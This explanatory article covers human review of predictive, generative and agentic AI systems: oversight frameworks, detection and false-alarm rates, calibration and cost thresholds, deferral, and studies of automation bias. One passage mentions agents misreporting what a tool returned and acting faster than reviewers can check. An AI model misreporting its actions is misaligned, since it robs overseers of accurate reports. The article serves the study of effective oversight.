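# What human reviewers inspect in predictive, generative and agentic AI systems

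## What are human reviewers of AI systems asked to inspect?

In human review of AI, a person, the reviewer, examines what an AI system has produced or proposes to do, and can accept, correct or stop it. Such review occurs in medical diagnosis, lending, recruitment and welfare administration, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems the Act classes as high-risk. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight, the broader term, as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and divides it into monitoring and intervening. In review, monitoring means examining a particular thing, the object of review, which may be a number, a page of text or a record of actions, depending on the system.

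### One refund, three systems

A customer tells an online retailer that a $180 coat never arrived and asks for a refund. Suppose first that the retailer uses a discriminative system, which assigns a label, score or probability to a case. The system uses the order, the courier's delivery record and the customer's history to compute a 72% probability that the claim is fraudulent. An employee on the fraud team sees this number and has one question to answer, whether the claim is fraudulent. That question has a true answer, even if nobody at the retailer ever learns it. The weight the 72% deserves depends on the system's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches observed frequency.

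A generative system composes open-ended content such as text or code, so the retailer can use one to draft the reply. The reviewer now reads 150 words containing an apology, a quotation from the policy on lost parcels, a promise of $180 within five working days and the offer of a voucher. The quoted clause may not exist, and the retailer may never have offered vouchers. False or fabricated content that a model presents as fact is called hallucination. A factually correct draft may still be too curt, or admit a liability that the retailer would rather not admit. Several quite different replies would have been fine, so the reviewer has no single correct answer to check the draft against.

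An agent, usually built on a language model, carries out many steps with tools and changes things outside the conversation. The retailer's agent looks up the order, queries the courier, pays the $180, edits the customer's record and sends the email. Its reviewer may see a plan beforehand, a request to approve the payment, or a log afterwards. The reviewer now has to check what the agent changed: whether the money went to the right card and only once, whether the edit overwrote something else in the record, and whether the email matches what happened. The retailer can repair the record and may recover the money, but it cannot unsend the email. A reviewer can stop an irreversible action like this only before the agent takes it.

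These kinds of system overlap. A language model can act as a classifier. If the retailer pasted the claim into a chatbot and asked for a fraud rating from one to five, the reviewer would again face a single score, even though a general-purpose text generator produced it. An agent also writes text, so whoever reviews the refund agent has to check the email as well as the payment, and the email poses all the same difficulties as the draft. The agent may even call the fraud model as one of its tools. It is therefore safer to sort review tasks by what the reviewer inspects than by the underlying technology.

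Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe the three kinds of system as a history in which oversight grew harder at each step. With discriminative systems, people looked at a single output, mainly to judge whether it was correct. Even then, the techniques that raised accuracy made the systems harder to explain, and much research went into helping users trust outputs to the right degree. Generative systems produce open-ended outputs that often have no single correct answer. They also hallucinate and have unreliable abilities that nobody programmed or foresaw. Agents add a large volume of intermediate actions and outputs, produced faster than a person can meaningfully review them. An agent may invent a tool that does not exist, call a real one with the wrong parameters or misreport what a tool returned, and the error then affects later steps of the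 plan. In the refund case, a misread courier record at step two leads to a payment at step three and a false entry in the customer's file at step four.

Mitchell and colleagues add that the person's role has changed too. An agent's user is often also its reviewer, and has to judge whether each step is safe and appropriate while pursuing their own goal.

The account is an argument in a position paper about what people have to process, and it does not rest on an experiment that gave the same reviewers all three kinds of system. It holds up well as a claim about how much reviewers have to inspect and how open-ended that material is, but it would fail as a ranking of how hard each individual check is. Anyone who compares two card numbers can see that a payment went to the wrong card, whereas it may be impossible to verify a fraud score on an honest-sounding claim from a desk. Improving a system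 also does not make its individual outputs easy to review. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), a study of face recognition, found that stricter security settings reduced the number of false matches but made the remaining ones harder for people to spot. It also found that two algorithms with comparable error rates could differ markedly in how many of their errors people caught.

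### Single cases, tests and audits

Reviewing a single refund file is one way to check the retailer's systems. Developers can also test the fraud model before release on thousands of old claims whose outcomes they already know. Months later, an auditor can pool the decisions and check whether customers in some districts are refused more often than customers elsewhere with similar claims, which may reveal a pattern that no single file would show. But the pooled results won't help the customer with the missing coat unless someone opens her file.

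Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers. In real-time oversight, a person acts on single outputs before harm occurs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. In systemic oversight, a designer watches for drift over many cases and eventually retrains the system. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, published by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. A working group there on job-matching platforms made nearly the same distinction, between reviewing individual matches to guard against individual risks and monitoring the algorithm's performance to guard against aggregate risks such as long-term discrimination.

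*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats monitoring system performance and making engineering decisions as separate from oversight, even if the same person does them. Kevin Baum and Markus Langer co-wrote both this paper and the later framework, so the difference looks more like a widening of the term than a dispute about facts. It still matters for measurement, because the share of errors a reviewer catches measures only case review. A high share doesn't show whether anyone would notice a bias across ten thousand cases.

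*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), treats the review of individual cases while a system is running as potentially the most consequential stage of oversight, because a person can still step in before the output takes effect. Mitchell and colleagues give another reason to review agents while they run: developers build them to work without step-by-step instructions, so no test before release can list every sequence of actions they might take. The EDPS also warns that organisations can come to treat the reviewer as a safety net that excuses releasing a poor system, and then skimp on testing.

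Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, a legal scholar at the Dagstuhl seminar, pointed out that monitoring may cover every output or only samples, and may be routine or happen only when an affected person asks for it. For case review, the retailer might have someone read every claim above $100, one in fifty of the rest, and any refusal that a customer disputes.

### Detection rate, false alarm and automation bias

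A reviewer who accepts or rejects an output can be right in two ways and wrong in two.

| | Reviewer rejects or corrects it | Reviewer accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI output is wrong** | Detection: an error caught | Miss: the error goes through |
| **The AI output is right** | False alarm: sound work thrown out | Correct acceptance |

The detection rate is the share of real errors that the reviewer finds, which is the left-hand cell of the top row divided by that row's total. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects, calculated the same way from the bottom row. A reviewer's false alarm, which is overruling the model when it was right, is easy to confuse with the fraud model's false positive, which is flagging an honest customer.

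The detection rate and the false-alarm rate need to be read together, because an employee who rejects everything has a detection rate of 100%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an experiment in which language models rather than people did the overseeing, illustrates its measures with a detection rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 58%. An overseer with these rates would catch almost every error but also reject more than half of the correct recommendations. Definitions also differ between studies, so rates with the same name may not be comparable. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a "hit" means accepting correct advice and a "false alarm" means accepting wrong advice, which the table above would count as a miss.

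*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using signal detection theory to interpret the detection rate and the false-alarm rate together. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell errors from sound outputs, from response bias, which is how readily the person reports an error given the same evidence. In the standard version, sensitivity is *d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*) and bias is *c* = −½[z(*H*) + z(*F*)], where *H* is the detection rate, *F* is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a distance from the mean of the normal curve, in standard deviations. A *d′* of zero means that the reviewer cannot tell errors from sound outputs, and a positive *c* means that the reviewer is reluctant to report errors.

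In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked a language-model judge's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors among the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct ratings. These rates give a *d′* of about 1.1, which means the experts could distinguish right from wrong ratings, and a *c* of about 0.7, which means they leaned towards letting ratings pass. They caught larger errors more often, flagging 55% of ratings that were four points off and 29% of those that were two points off.

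As an illustration, if the retailer's fraud team had those same two rates and 50 of the fraud model's 1,000 verdicts were wrong, the team would catch 22 of the wrong verdicts and miss 28. It would also reject 95 of the 950 correct verdicts. If every rejection reversed the outcome, the retailer would end up with 123 wrong decisions, compared with 50 without review. Most of these errors would come from the 10% false-alarm rate, because correct verdicts are so much more common than wrong ones. If a rejection only sent the file to a colleague for a second look, the result would be much better, and the main drawback would be the colleague's extra work.

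Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite contrary evidence, or without looking for any. Sterz and colleagues note that it becomes especially likely with systems that work well, since it is rational to pay less attention when the last several hundred outputs were fine. If nothing bad follows for a while, this habit can become what Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". In the table, automation bias moves cases from the left-hand column to the right. It can do this through response bias, when a reviewer sees the problem but defers anyway, or by lowering sensitivity, when a reviewer never opens the courier's record. Encouragement to speak up could help the first reviewer but would do little for the second.

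### What a reviewer needs in order to matter

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person's oversight is effective if and only if four conditions hold. The person must have causal power (a real ability to change the system or its effects), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and what would avert it), self-control (the ability to choose a course of action and carry it through), and fitting intentions (wanting to reduce the risk). The Dagstuhl working group on definitions arrived at the same four conditions. Each can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

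A reviewer who only appears to have a choice lacks causal power. The EDPS gives the example of Ofqual, the English exams regulator, which used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the external advisory group set up by the regulator had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

Access to the facts can fail at three points, which Gaube and colleagues call availability, detection and interpretation. Suppose the courier left the coat with a neighbour. The note about this may be in a system that the retailer's employee cannot open. The employee may overlook it because it is under three other panels on the screen. Or the employee may read it and conclude that the customer is lying, when in fact the neighbour forgot to bring the parcel round.

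Time affects at least two of the four conditions, though it is not one of them. A reviewer with a few seconds per case cannot gather the facts, and Sterz and colleagues observe that if the option to override lasts only a split second, the reviewer also loses the power to intervene. Exhaustion and boredom both weaken self-control. Monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles, for example, can be so uneventful that an ordinary person's mind wanders. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) therefore treats self-control as partly a matter of job design, and recommends giving reviewers stimulating tasks and some autonomy.

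Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off the list because being competent at a task roughly means knowing what to do and being able to do it, and the other conditions already cover both. They still think that a reviewer without competence is unlikely to be effective. This creates a difficulty in practice, because organisations often automate the tasks that a machine does better than their staff. Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on industrial automation, which both the EDPS and Mitchell and colleagues discuss, describes how operators have to check a system that was installed because it outperforms them, while their own skill fades from lack of use.

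Poland's public employment service had several of these shortages at once. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but according to the EDPS, they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

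The remaining condition, a reason to care, depends heavily on the employer. Under Robodebt, the Australian scheme that from 2016 to 2019 matched tax data against welfare claims and issued debt notices, staff could in theory override the system's output. But performance targets rewarded the number of notices, and many employees processed them without proper review. In a more controlled setting, researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. The EDPS reports that the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

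Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions together are what make a person morally responsible for an outcome. On this view, an employee who approves forty refunds an hour, without access to the courier's data or a working way to refuse, is not morally responsible for a bad payment, even if the retailer's procedures name that employee as its checker.

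## What does a confidence score tell the reviewer of a prediction?

A reviewer of a single prediction usually sees the case, a label or score, and sometimes an explanation. For the missing coat, the retailer's employee would see the order, the courier's record, the 72% probability of fraud, and perhaps a note that two earlier refund claims had raised it. Some systems give the probability of one outcome, here fraud, while others give a label and the system's confidence in it. In a yes-or-no task, the two formats are equivalent. A 72% probability of fraud is the label "fraud" at 72% confidence, and a 10% probability of fraud is the label "honest" at 90% confidence.

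### Calibration and its measurement

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(*Ŷ* = *Y* | *P̂* = *p*) = *p*, for every *p* between 0 and 1,

where *Y* is the true label, *Ŷ* the predicted label and *P̂* the stated confidence. Of all the cases with a confidence of 0.8, 80% should have the right label. Nobody can check this exactly, because a finite set of cases has too few at each value of *p*. Researchers therefore sort the cases into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's accuracy with its mean confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

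ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |acc_m − conf_m|

Suppose a model labels 100 claims. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 0.9 and gets 48 right, so its accuracy is 0.8 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.6 and gets 24 right, so the gap is zero. Weighting each gap by its share of the claims gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. This single figure doesn't show that all of the calibration error is in the more confident group, where a reviewer is least likely to look for it.

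Overconfidence in some cases can also cancel out underconfidence in others within the same bin. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work showing that ECE tends to understate miscalibration because of binning, and reports the Brier score alongside it. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. For the 100 claims it is 0.198. If the model had stated 0.8 for the first 60, its ECE would drop to zero but its Brier score would only drop to 0.192. Changing the stated confidence this way leaves nearly all of the Brier score in place because it doesn't help separate the correct labels from the wrong ones.

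Developers often correct confidence after training. Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of 2017 were systematically overconfident, and recommended temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a single number chosen on held-out cases. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this leaves accuracy unchanged. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), a related correction left an AI system's accuracy at 68.9% but brought its stated confidence closer to how often it was right, cutting ECE from 0.182 to 0.048.

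Reviewers can no longer safely assume the overconfidence reported in 2017. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that newer image classifiers were underconfident on familiar data. One of these, ConvNeXt, was 86.2% accurate with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, and temperature scaling reduced its ECE to 0.016. An older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated before any correction, with an ECE of 0.038. A reviewer who discounts every high confidence score may therefore be adjusting in the wrong direction.

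### Calibration without discrimination

Suppose 5% of the retailer's refund claims are fraudulent. A model that gives every claim a 5% probability of fraud is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which claims to look at. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian et al., 2026) treats this as the weakest form of calibration, in which all cases fall into a single group. In the strongest form, the probability is right for every combination of features the model can use. Most models fall between these two, so the 72% on the screen describes a group of claims that resemble this one in the ways the model can detect. Which group a case should belong to is an old statistical puzzle called the reference class problem.

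A model's ability to give higher scores to fraudulent claims than to honest ones is called discrimination (in the statistical sense). A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen fraudulent claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. It is 0.5 for the model that gives every claim a score of 5%, and 1 for a model that ranks every fraudulent claim above every honest one. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate it with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 in data on 894 women. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the ranking and the AUROC unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then appear to need no advanced surgery.

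Even when a model has both properties, a reviewer cannot use its scores to separate right from wrong predictions that share the same score. If the 60 claims at 0.9 had been properly calibrated, 54 of the labels would have been right and six wrong. A reviewer who looked only at the score would have a *d′* of zero within that group. To find the six wrong labels, the reviewer needs evidence that the score does not already reflect, such as the courier's note about the neighbour.

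Calibration also assumes that each case has one right label. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) notes that all the standard correction methods make this assumption. It fits the refund claim, where the coat either arrived or did not, much better than a judgement on whether a comment is abusive, where careful annotators may disagree. When they do, a calibrated 80% may mean only that the label matches the majority's 80% of the time.

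### From a score to a decision

Whether 72% is enough to refuse a refund depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Let *p* be the probability of fraud, C_FP the cost of refusing an honest customer and C_FN the cost of paying a fraudulent one. Refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, and paying has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Refusal is cheaper when

(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN,

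which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

This assumes that correct decisions have zero cost. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) shows that any table of costs can be converted to meet this assumption by subtracting, for each true outcome, the cost of the correct decision from the cost of every decision.

If refusing an honest customer over an $80 pair of shoes costs the retailer $20 in complaints and lost goodwill, the threshold for refusing is a fraud probability of 20 / (20 + 80) = 0.2. At a fraud probability of 25%, refusing costs $15 on average and paying costs $20, so the retailer should refuse even though the customer is probably honest. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) similarly shows that it can be rational to block a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. In its example, blocking a legitimate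 payment costs $20 and blocking a fraudulent one gains $20, while approving a payment earns 2% of the amount if it is legitimate and loses all of it if it is fraudulent. The threshold is then about 15% for a $100 payment and about 4% for a $1,000 one.

The formula doesn't specify whose costs to count. For the $180 coat, with the same $20 for lost goodwill, the threshold is 10%. But an honest customer who is refused also loses $180. If the retailer counts that loss too, C_FP rises to $200 and the threshold to about 53%. The retailer would then pay a claim scored at 30% instead of refusing it, even though the score, the model and the calibration are unchanged.

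Van Calster and colleagues argue that a threshold should come from medical arguments rather than from finding the value that maximises some statistic. For ADNEX, a common recommendation is 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%. A reviewer who does not know the threshold and assumes it is 50% will overturn many decisions that correctly reflect how harmful each kind of error is.

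The threshold also works only if the probabilities are calibrated, as the ADNEX scores divided by 100 show. For scores that rank cases reliably but aren't calibrated, Ling and Sheng describe trying different thresholds on past cases and keeping the one whose errors would have done the least harm overall.

### Changed data and neglected groups

A model that was calibrated one year can be miscalibrated the next because the base rate has changed. Elkan proved how to adjust a probability when only the base rate changes. The correction multiplies the old odds by the new base-rate odds and divides by the old base-rate odds. Suppose the fraud model was calibrated when 20% of claims were fraudulent, and the share is now 5%. The odds of fraud for the coat were 0.72 / 0.28, or about 2.6. The base-rate odds have fallen from 0.25 to about 0.053, so the new odds are about 0.54 and the probability of fraud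 is about 35%. That is still well above the retailer's 10% threshold but below the 53% threshold that includes the customer's loss.

The correction works only if fraudulent and honest claims both still look the way they used to. Once fraudsters adapt their claims to evade the model, no formula of this kind will correct the score.

Hekler and colleagues tested how calibration changes when the data change, using images with 19 types of corruption at five levels of severity. The older networks became more overconfident as the images got worse. The newer ones started out underconfident, so the same drift brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. Temperature scaling removed the underconfidence that would have offset the drift, and for one newer model, EVA, it raised the ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level of severity and by 0.034 at the fifth. These results are for image classifiers and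 carried over poorly even to medical scans, so they give no reason to expect a fraud model to err in a particular direction. But they are a reason to check calibration on recent cases from the place where reviewers use the score.

A confidence score can be accurate on average across all customers but too low for some groups and too high for others. Suppose the model gives a fraud probability of 0.7 to 100 claims from each of two districts, and 80 of them are fraudulent in one district and 60 in the other. The pooled rate is 0.7, which matches the score, but the score is too low for the first district and too high for the second, where honest customers will face undeserved suspicion. Multicalibration means calibration within each of many groups, which may overlap. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) measures it partly by computing a calibration error for every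 group and reporting the largest, so that averaging doesn't hide a large error in a small group.

Firms have been slow to adopt multicalibration. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) argue in *MCGrad* that this is because existing methods require someone to list the groups by hand, do not scale, or may harm other aspects of performance. Their method does not need a hand-made list, and they report that it runs in hundreds of production models at Meta. A reviewer is unlikely to notice miscalibration from single cases, because a miscalibrated score of 0.7 looks the same as a well-calibrated one.

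### Which cases reach a person

Organisations also use scores to decide which cases a reviewer sees. In the simplest arrangement, abstention, the model decides a case alone if its confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise passes it to a person. *Careful Judge* (2026) uses such a rule. With a confidence threshold of 80%, the coat claim at 72% goes to an employee, while claims with a fraud probability of 95% or 3% do not.

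Abstention, in which the model refers claims below a confidence threshold to a reviewer, saves work but leaves confident mistakes undetected. If the model is calibrated and its average confidence on the claims above the threshold is 0.95, about one in twenty of those decisions is wrong, and nobody checks any of them. The reviewer sees only the hard cases, where the model was of little help.

Confidence scores also don't reflect the retailer's costs. Confidence is lowest at a fraud probability of 50%, but the retailer's threshold for the coat was 10%. A claim at 15% is classified as "honest" with 85% confidence, so the system would pay it without review, even though refusing it would be cheaper by the retailer's own costs. If the aim is to review close decisions, a person should see the claims whose fraud probability is near the cost threshold.

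Learning to defer takes the reviewer's ability into account as well as the model's. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) traces the training of a predictor together with a rule for handing cases over to work by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, and the inclusion of human experts' decisions in the cost to Madras and colleagues. In the version that Nalisnick and colleagues analyse, where every error costs the same, the system should hand over a case exactly when the person is more likely to be right than the model:

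P(person is right | *x*) > max P(label | *x*),

where *x* is the information available to the system. If the model is 72% confident and employees are right on 80% of similar claims, the claim goes to an employee. If the model is only 55% confident but employees do no better than a coin toss, the model keeps it. An abstention rule would have passed that second claim to a person for no benefit.

However, the people worth asking often know something the system does not. Suppose employees are right on 70% of claims like the one for the coat, so the rule leaves these claims with the model, which is right on 72%. In half of the claims, the employee can find a courier's note and is right 95% of the time. In the other half there is no note, and the employee is right 45% of the time. If the model's accuracy is 72% in both halves, the ideal split would hand over only the claims with a note and get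 83.5% of all the claims right. The system cannot make that split because the note is not in its data, so accuracy stays at 72%. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this loss disappears only when the hidden information never changes who is the better judge. They also note that the more detail a routing system has to model about what the person knows, the closer it comes to making the person unnecessary.

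One partial remedy is to obtain more information before anyone decides. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) gives the example of a bank that screens transactions for fraud. Its system chooses which of two models should judge a transaction and whether to pay first for the account's recent history or a report on the device. Similarly, the retailer could request the courier's notes for claims where they are likely to affect the decision. Deferral also requires someone to spend time finding out how often employees are right on each kind of claim.

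### A reviewer with information of their own

An employee who receives the claim has to combine the score with their own impression, and both may rest on the same facts. If the customer's two earlier claims already raised the score to 72%, an employee who becomes more suspicious after reading about them counts them twice. Nalisnick and colleagues found a similar effect when they mathematically combined image classifiers with people's labels for the same images. The best-calibrated classifier never produced the best combination. But it did in a test on skin lesions, where the simulated human had only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, none of which the classifier used.

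*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) assumes only that a rational reviewer who would refuse a claim would not switch to paying it because the score, or their own suspicion, had gone up. It proves that a perfectly calibrated score can leave such a reviewer unable to make the best decisions.

The refund desk can show how. Suppose the model gives 40% to claims from houses and 60% to claims from apartment blocks, without telling the employee why. The employee becomes suspicious when the courier has a signature. At a house, a signature usually means that the customer got the parcel. In a block it is often a neighbour's, while parcels left unsigned in the lobby attract false claims. With 100 claims of each kind, the shares that are fraudulent might be:

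| | Employee not suspicious | Employee suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| **Score 40% (houses)** | 10% | 70% |
| **Score 60% (blocks)** | 75% | 45% |

The average fraud rate in each row equals its score, so the model is calibrated. The employee's suspicion is also informative, since 57.5% of the suspicious-looking claims are fraudulent, against 42.5% of the others. If refusing an honest claim is as bad as paying a fraudulent one, the best policy is to refuse the claims in the 70% and 75% cells and pay the rest, which gives 110 wrong decisions out of 400. But an employee who refuses a suspicious claim scored 40% will also refuse a suspicious one scored 60%, and will therefore make at least 120 wrong decisions.

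Human-aligned calibration rules out this kind of reversal. The score must be calibrated and also aligned with the reviewer's own confidence. Aligned means that if the score and the reviewer's confidence in an outcome both rise or stay the same, the true frequency of that outcome can fall by at most a small tolerance α, except in a small fraction of cases. One way to achieve this is to calibrate the score separately at each level of the reviewer's confidence. In the example, the screen would show 45% to an employee who was suspicious of a claim from a block, and refusing claims above 50% would then be the best policy. This method requires employees to record their own view before they see the score, and the retailer needs enough past cases at every level of suspicion.

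The first evidence came from existing data on four tasks, such as naming the city in a photograph. People with AI advice outperformed the AI alone only on the city task, which also had the least misalignment. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez urged caution because the tasks differed in other ways. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) reports their follow-up experiment on 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile, saw the AI's confidence and could then revise their guess. In three groups the AI was perfectly calibrated by design, and the researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards participants saw. When the first guess was not the best one, participants in the two better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the third.

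That difference came from changing the participants' own information, which the designer of a fraud score cannot do. When the researchers instead recalibrated the scores for the worst-aligned group, the gain was about 2 percentage points, and the evidence for any gain was weak among participants whose first guess was not the best one. The recalibration removed a little under half of the largest misalignment, and the researchers expect closer alignment to help more. In theory, the best way to use the scores can also be learned more efficiently when alignment is perfect (*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, 2026).

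## Do reviewers catch wrong predictions?

### Hotline staff and radiologists

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its child-welfare hotline staff a tool that scores reports of suspected abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. A higher score means the county is more likely to receive another report about the children or to remove them from their home. A fault then made the tool miscalculate some inputs, often by reading a zero where the family had a record, so some of the scores that staff saw were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out what the scores should have been and compared both versions with the staff's decisions on 11,802 referrals. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

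Staff had to decide whether to send an investigator. They took notice of the tool, because after its launch they investigated 71% of the highest-risk cases, up from 58%, while the overall rate stayed at about 45%. But they also used their own judgment. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The county then provided services in more than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases, which suggests that staff were right to investigate them.

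Staff were less successful at catching scores that were too high. The highest scores carried a "mandatory" flag, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop such a case. They investigated 57% of the cases flagged by mistake, compared with 66% of all flagged cases. These figures don't show that anyone noticed a wrong score, because a worker who has just heard a frightening call can send an investigator without considering the score.

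Radiologists did much worse in the experiment reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. They believed the suggestions came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
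|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The two columns cover different sets of mammograms, so they don't show how well the same people would have rated the 12 mammograms without any suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI system was simulated.

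Experience helped more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI reported a false finding, the inexperienced readers gave an "unremarkable" rating in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings both times. One possible reason for the difference from the mammography experiment is that the AI marked a particular spot on the scan, which an expert could examine and dismiss, whereas a suggested category doesn't tell the radiologist where to look. But 30 readings per group are too few to be conclusive.

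### Confidence scores, explanations and thinking first

A displayed confidence score should help reviewers see which predictions to doubt. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested this in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. They asked 72 online workers to guess from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After guessing, participants saw information from a model and chose between their own answer and the model's. They learned the correct answer after each case.

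Participants who saw the model's confidence used its answer more often when that confidence was above 80%, as the designers had hoped, but their final answers were no more accurate. Participants were right in 65% of cases on their own, and the model was right in 75%. The model was more accurate than participants even when its confidence was low, so a low score was a good reason to doubt its answer but not to prefer their own. When its confidence was high, their own answers rarely differed from the model's.

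In half of the groups, participants also knew the person's marital status, which was not an input to the model. This made no difference to their accuracy, perhaps because marital status adds too little to the prediction. The model was 83% accurate on test data without it and 84% accurate with it.

Zhang and colleagues then gave nine new participants a chart of how much each attribute had pushed the prediction up or down. The chart changed neither their reliance on the model nor their accuracy. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

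*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) provides stronger evidence that explanations fail to expose errors. Its 199 participants looked at photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them by estimated carbohydrate reduction and similarity of flavour. In a quarter of cases, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates, so its suggestion was wrong.

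In those cases, people working without AI picked the right ingredient to remove 49% of the time, compared with 8% for people who saw the AI's suggestion and explanation. The explanation described the merits of the replacement, which may have made the suggestion more convincing without drawing attention to the ingredient the AI had missed.

Buçinca and colleagues also tested three "cognitive forcing functions", designs meant to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. One hid the suggestion until participants clicked a button, another asked them to answer first and let them revise afterwards, and the third made them wait 30 seconds. When the AI was wrong, the three designs together raised the share of correct choices from 8% to 27%, still well below the share for people working without the AI. The designs did not differ significantly from each other.

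Over all cases, however, people were right 57% of the time with a forcing function and 56% without one. Since the AI was wrong in a quarter of cases, this implies that correct choices on the other three quarters fell from roughly 72% to 67%. Participants caught more errors but also made less use of good suggestions. This tradeoff is worthwhile if missing an error does much more harm than rejecting a correct suggestion, but of little use if the two are equally harmful. Forcing functions may also be hard to keep in place, because participants tended to like and trust the AI less in the conditions where they resisted its errors best. The benefits were greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

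### Discriminatory recommendations

Reviewers may also fail because they have preferences of their own. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied this in the hiring and lending experiment mentioned earlier, in which professionals were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The 1,411 professionals, from Italy and Germany, each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Some decided alone, some with a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some with a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had and warned those with the generic AI that it could lead them to discriminate.

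Without AI, participants tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI participants discriminated against women. Participants also favoured Germans, and the fair AI did not reduce this preference.

Yet they followed the recommendations only weakly. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the main problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on algorithms, rather than automation bias. But the two can occur together, because a person who ignores many recommendations can still choose more men if the ones they accept favour men.

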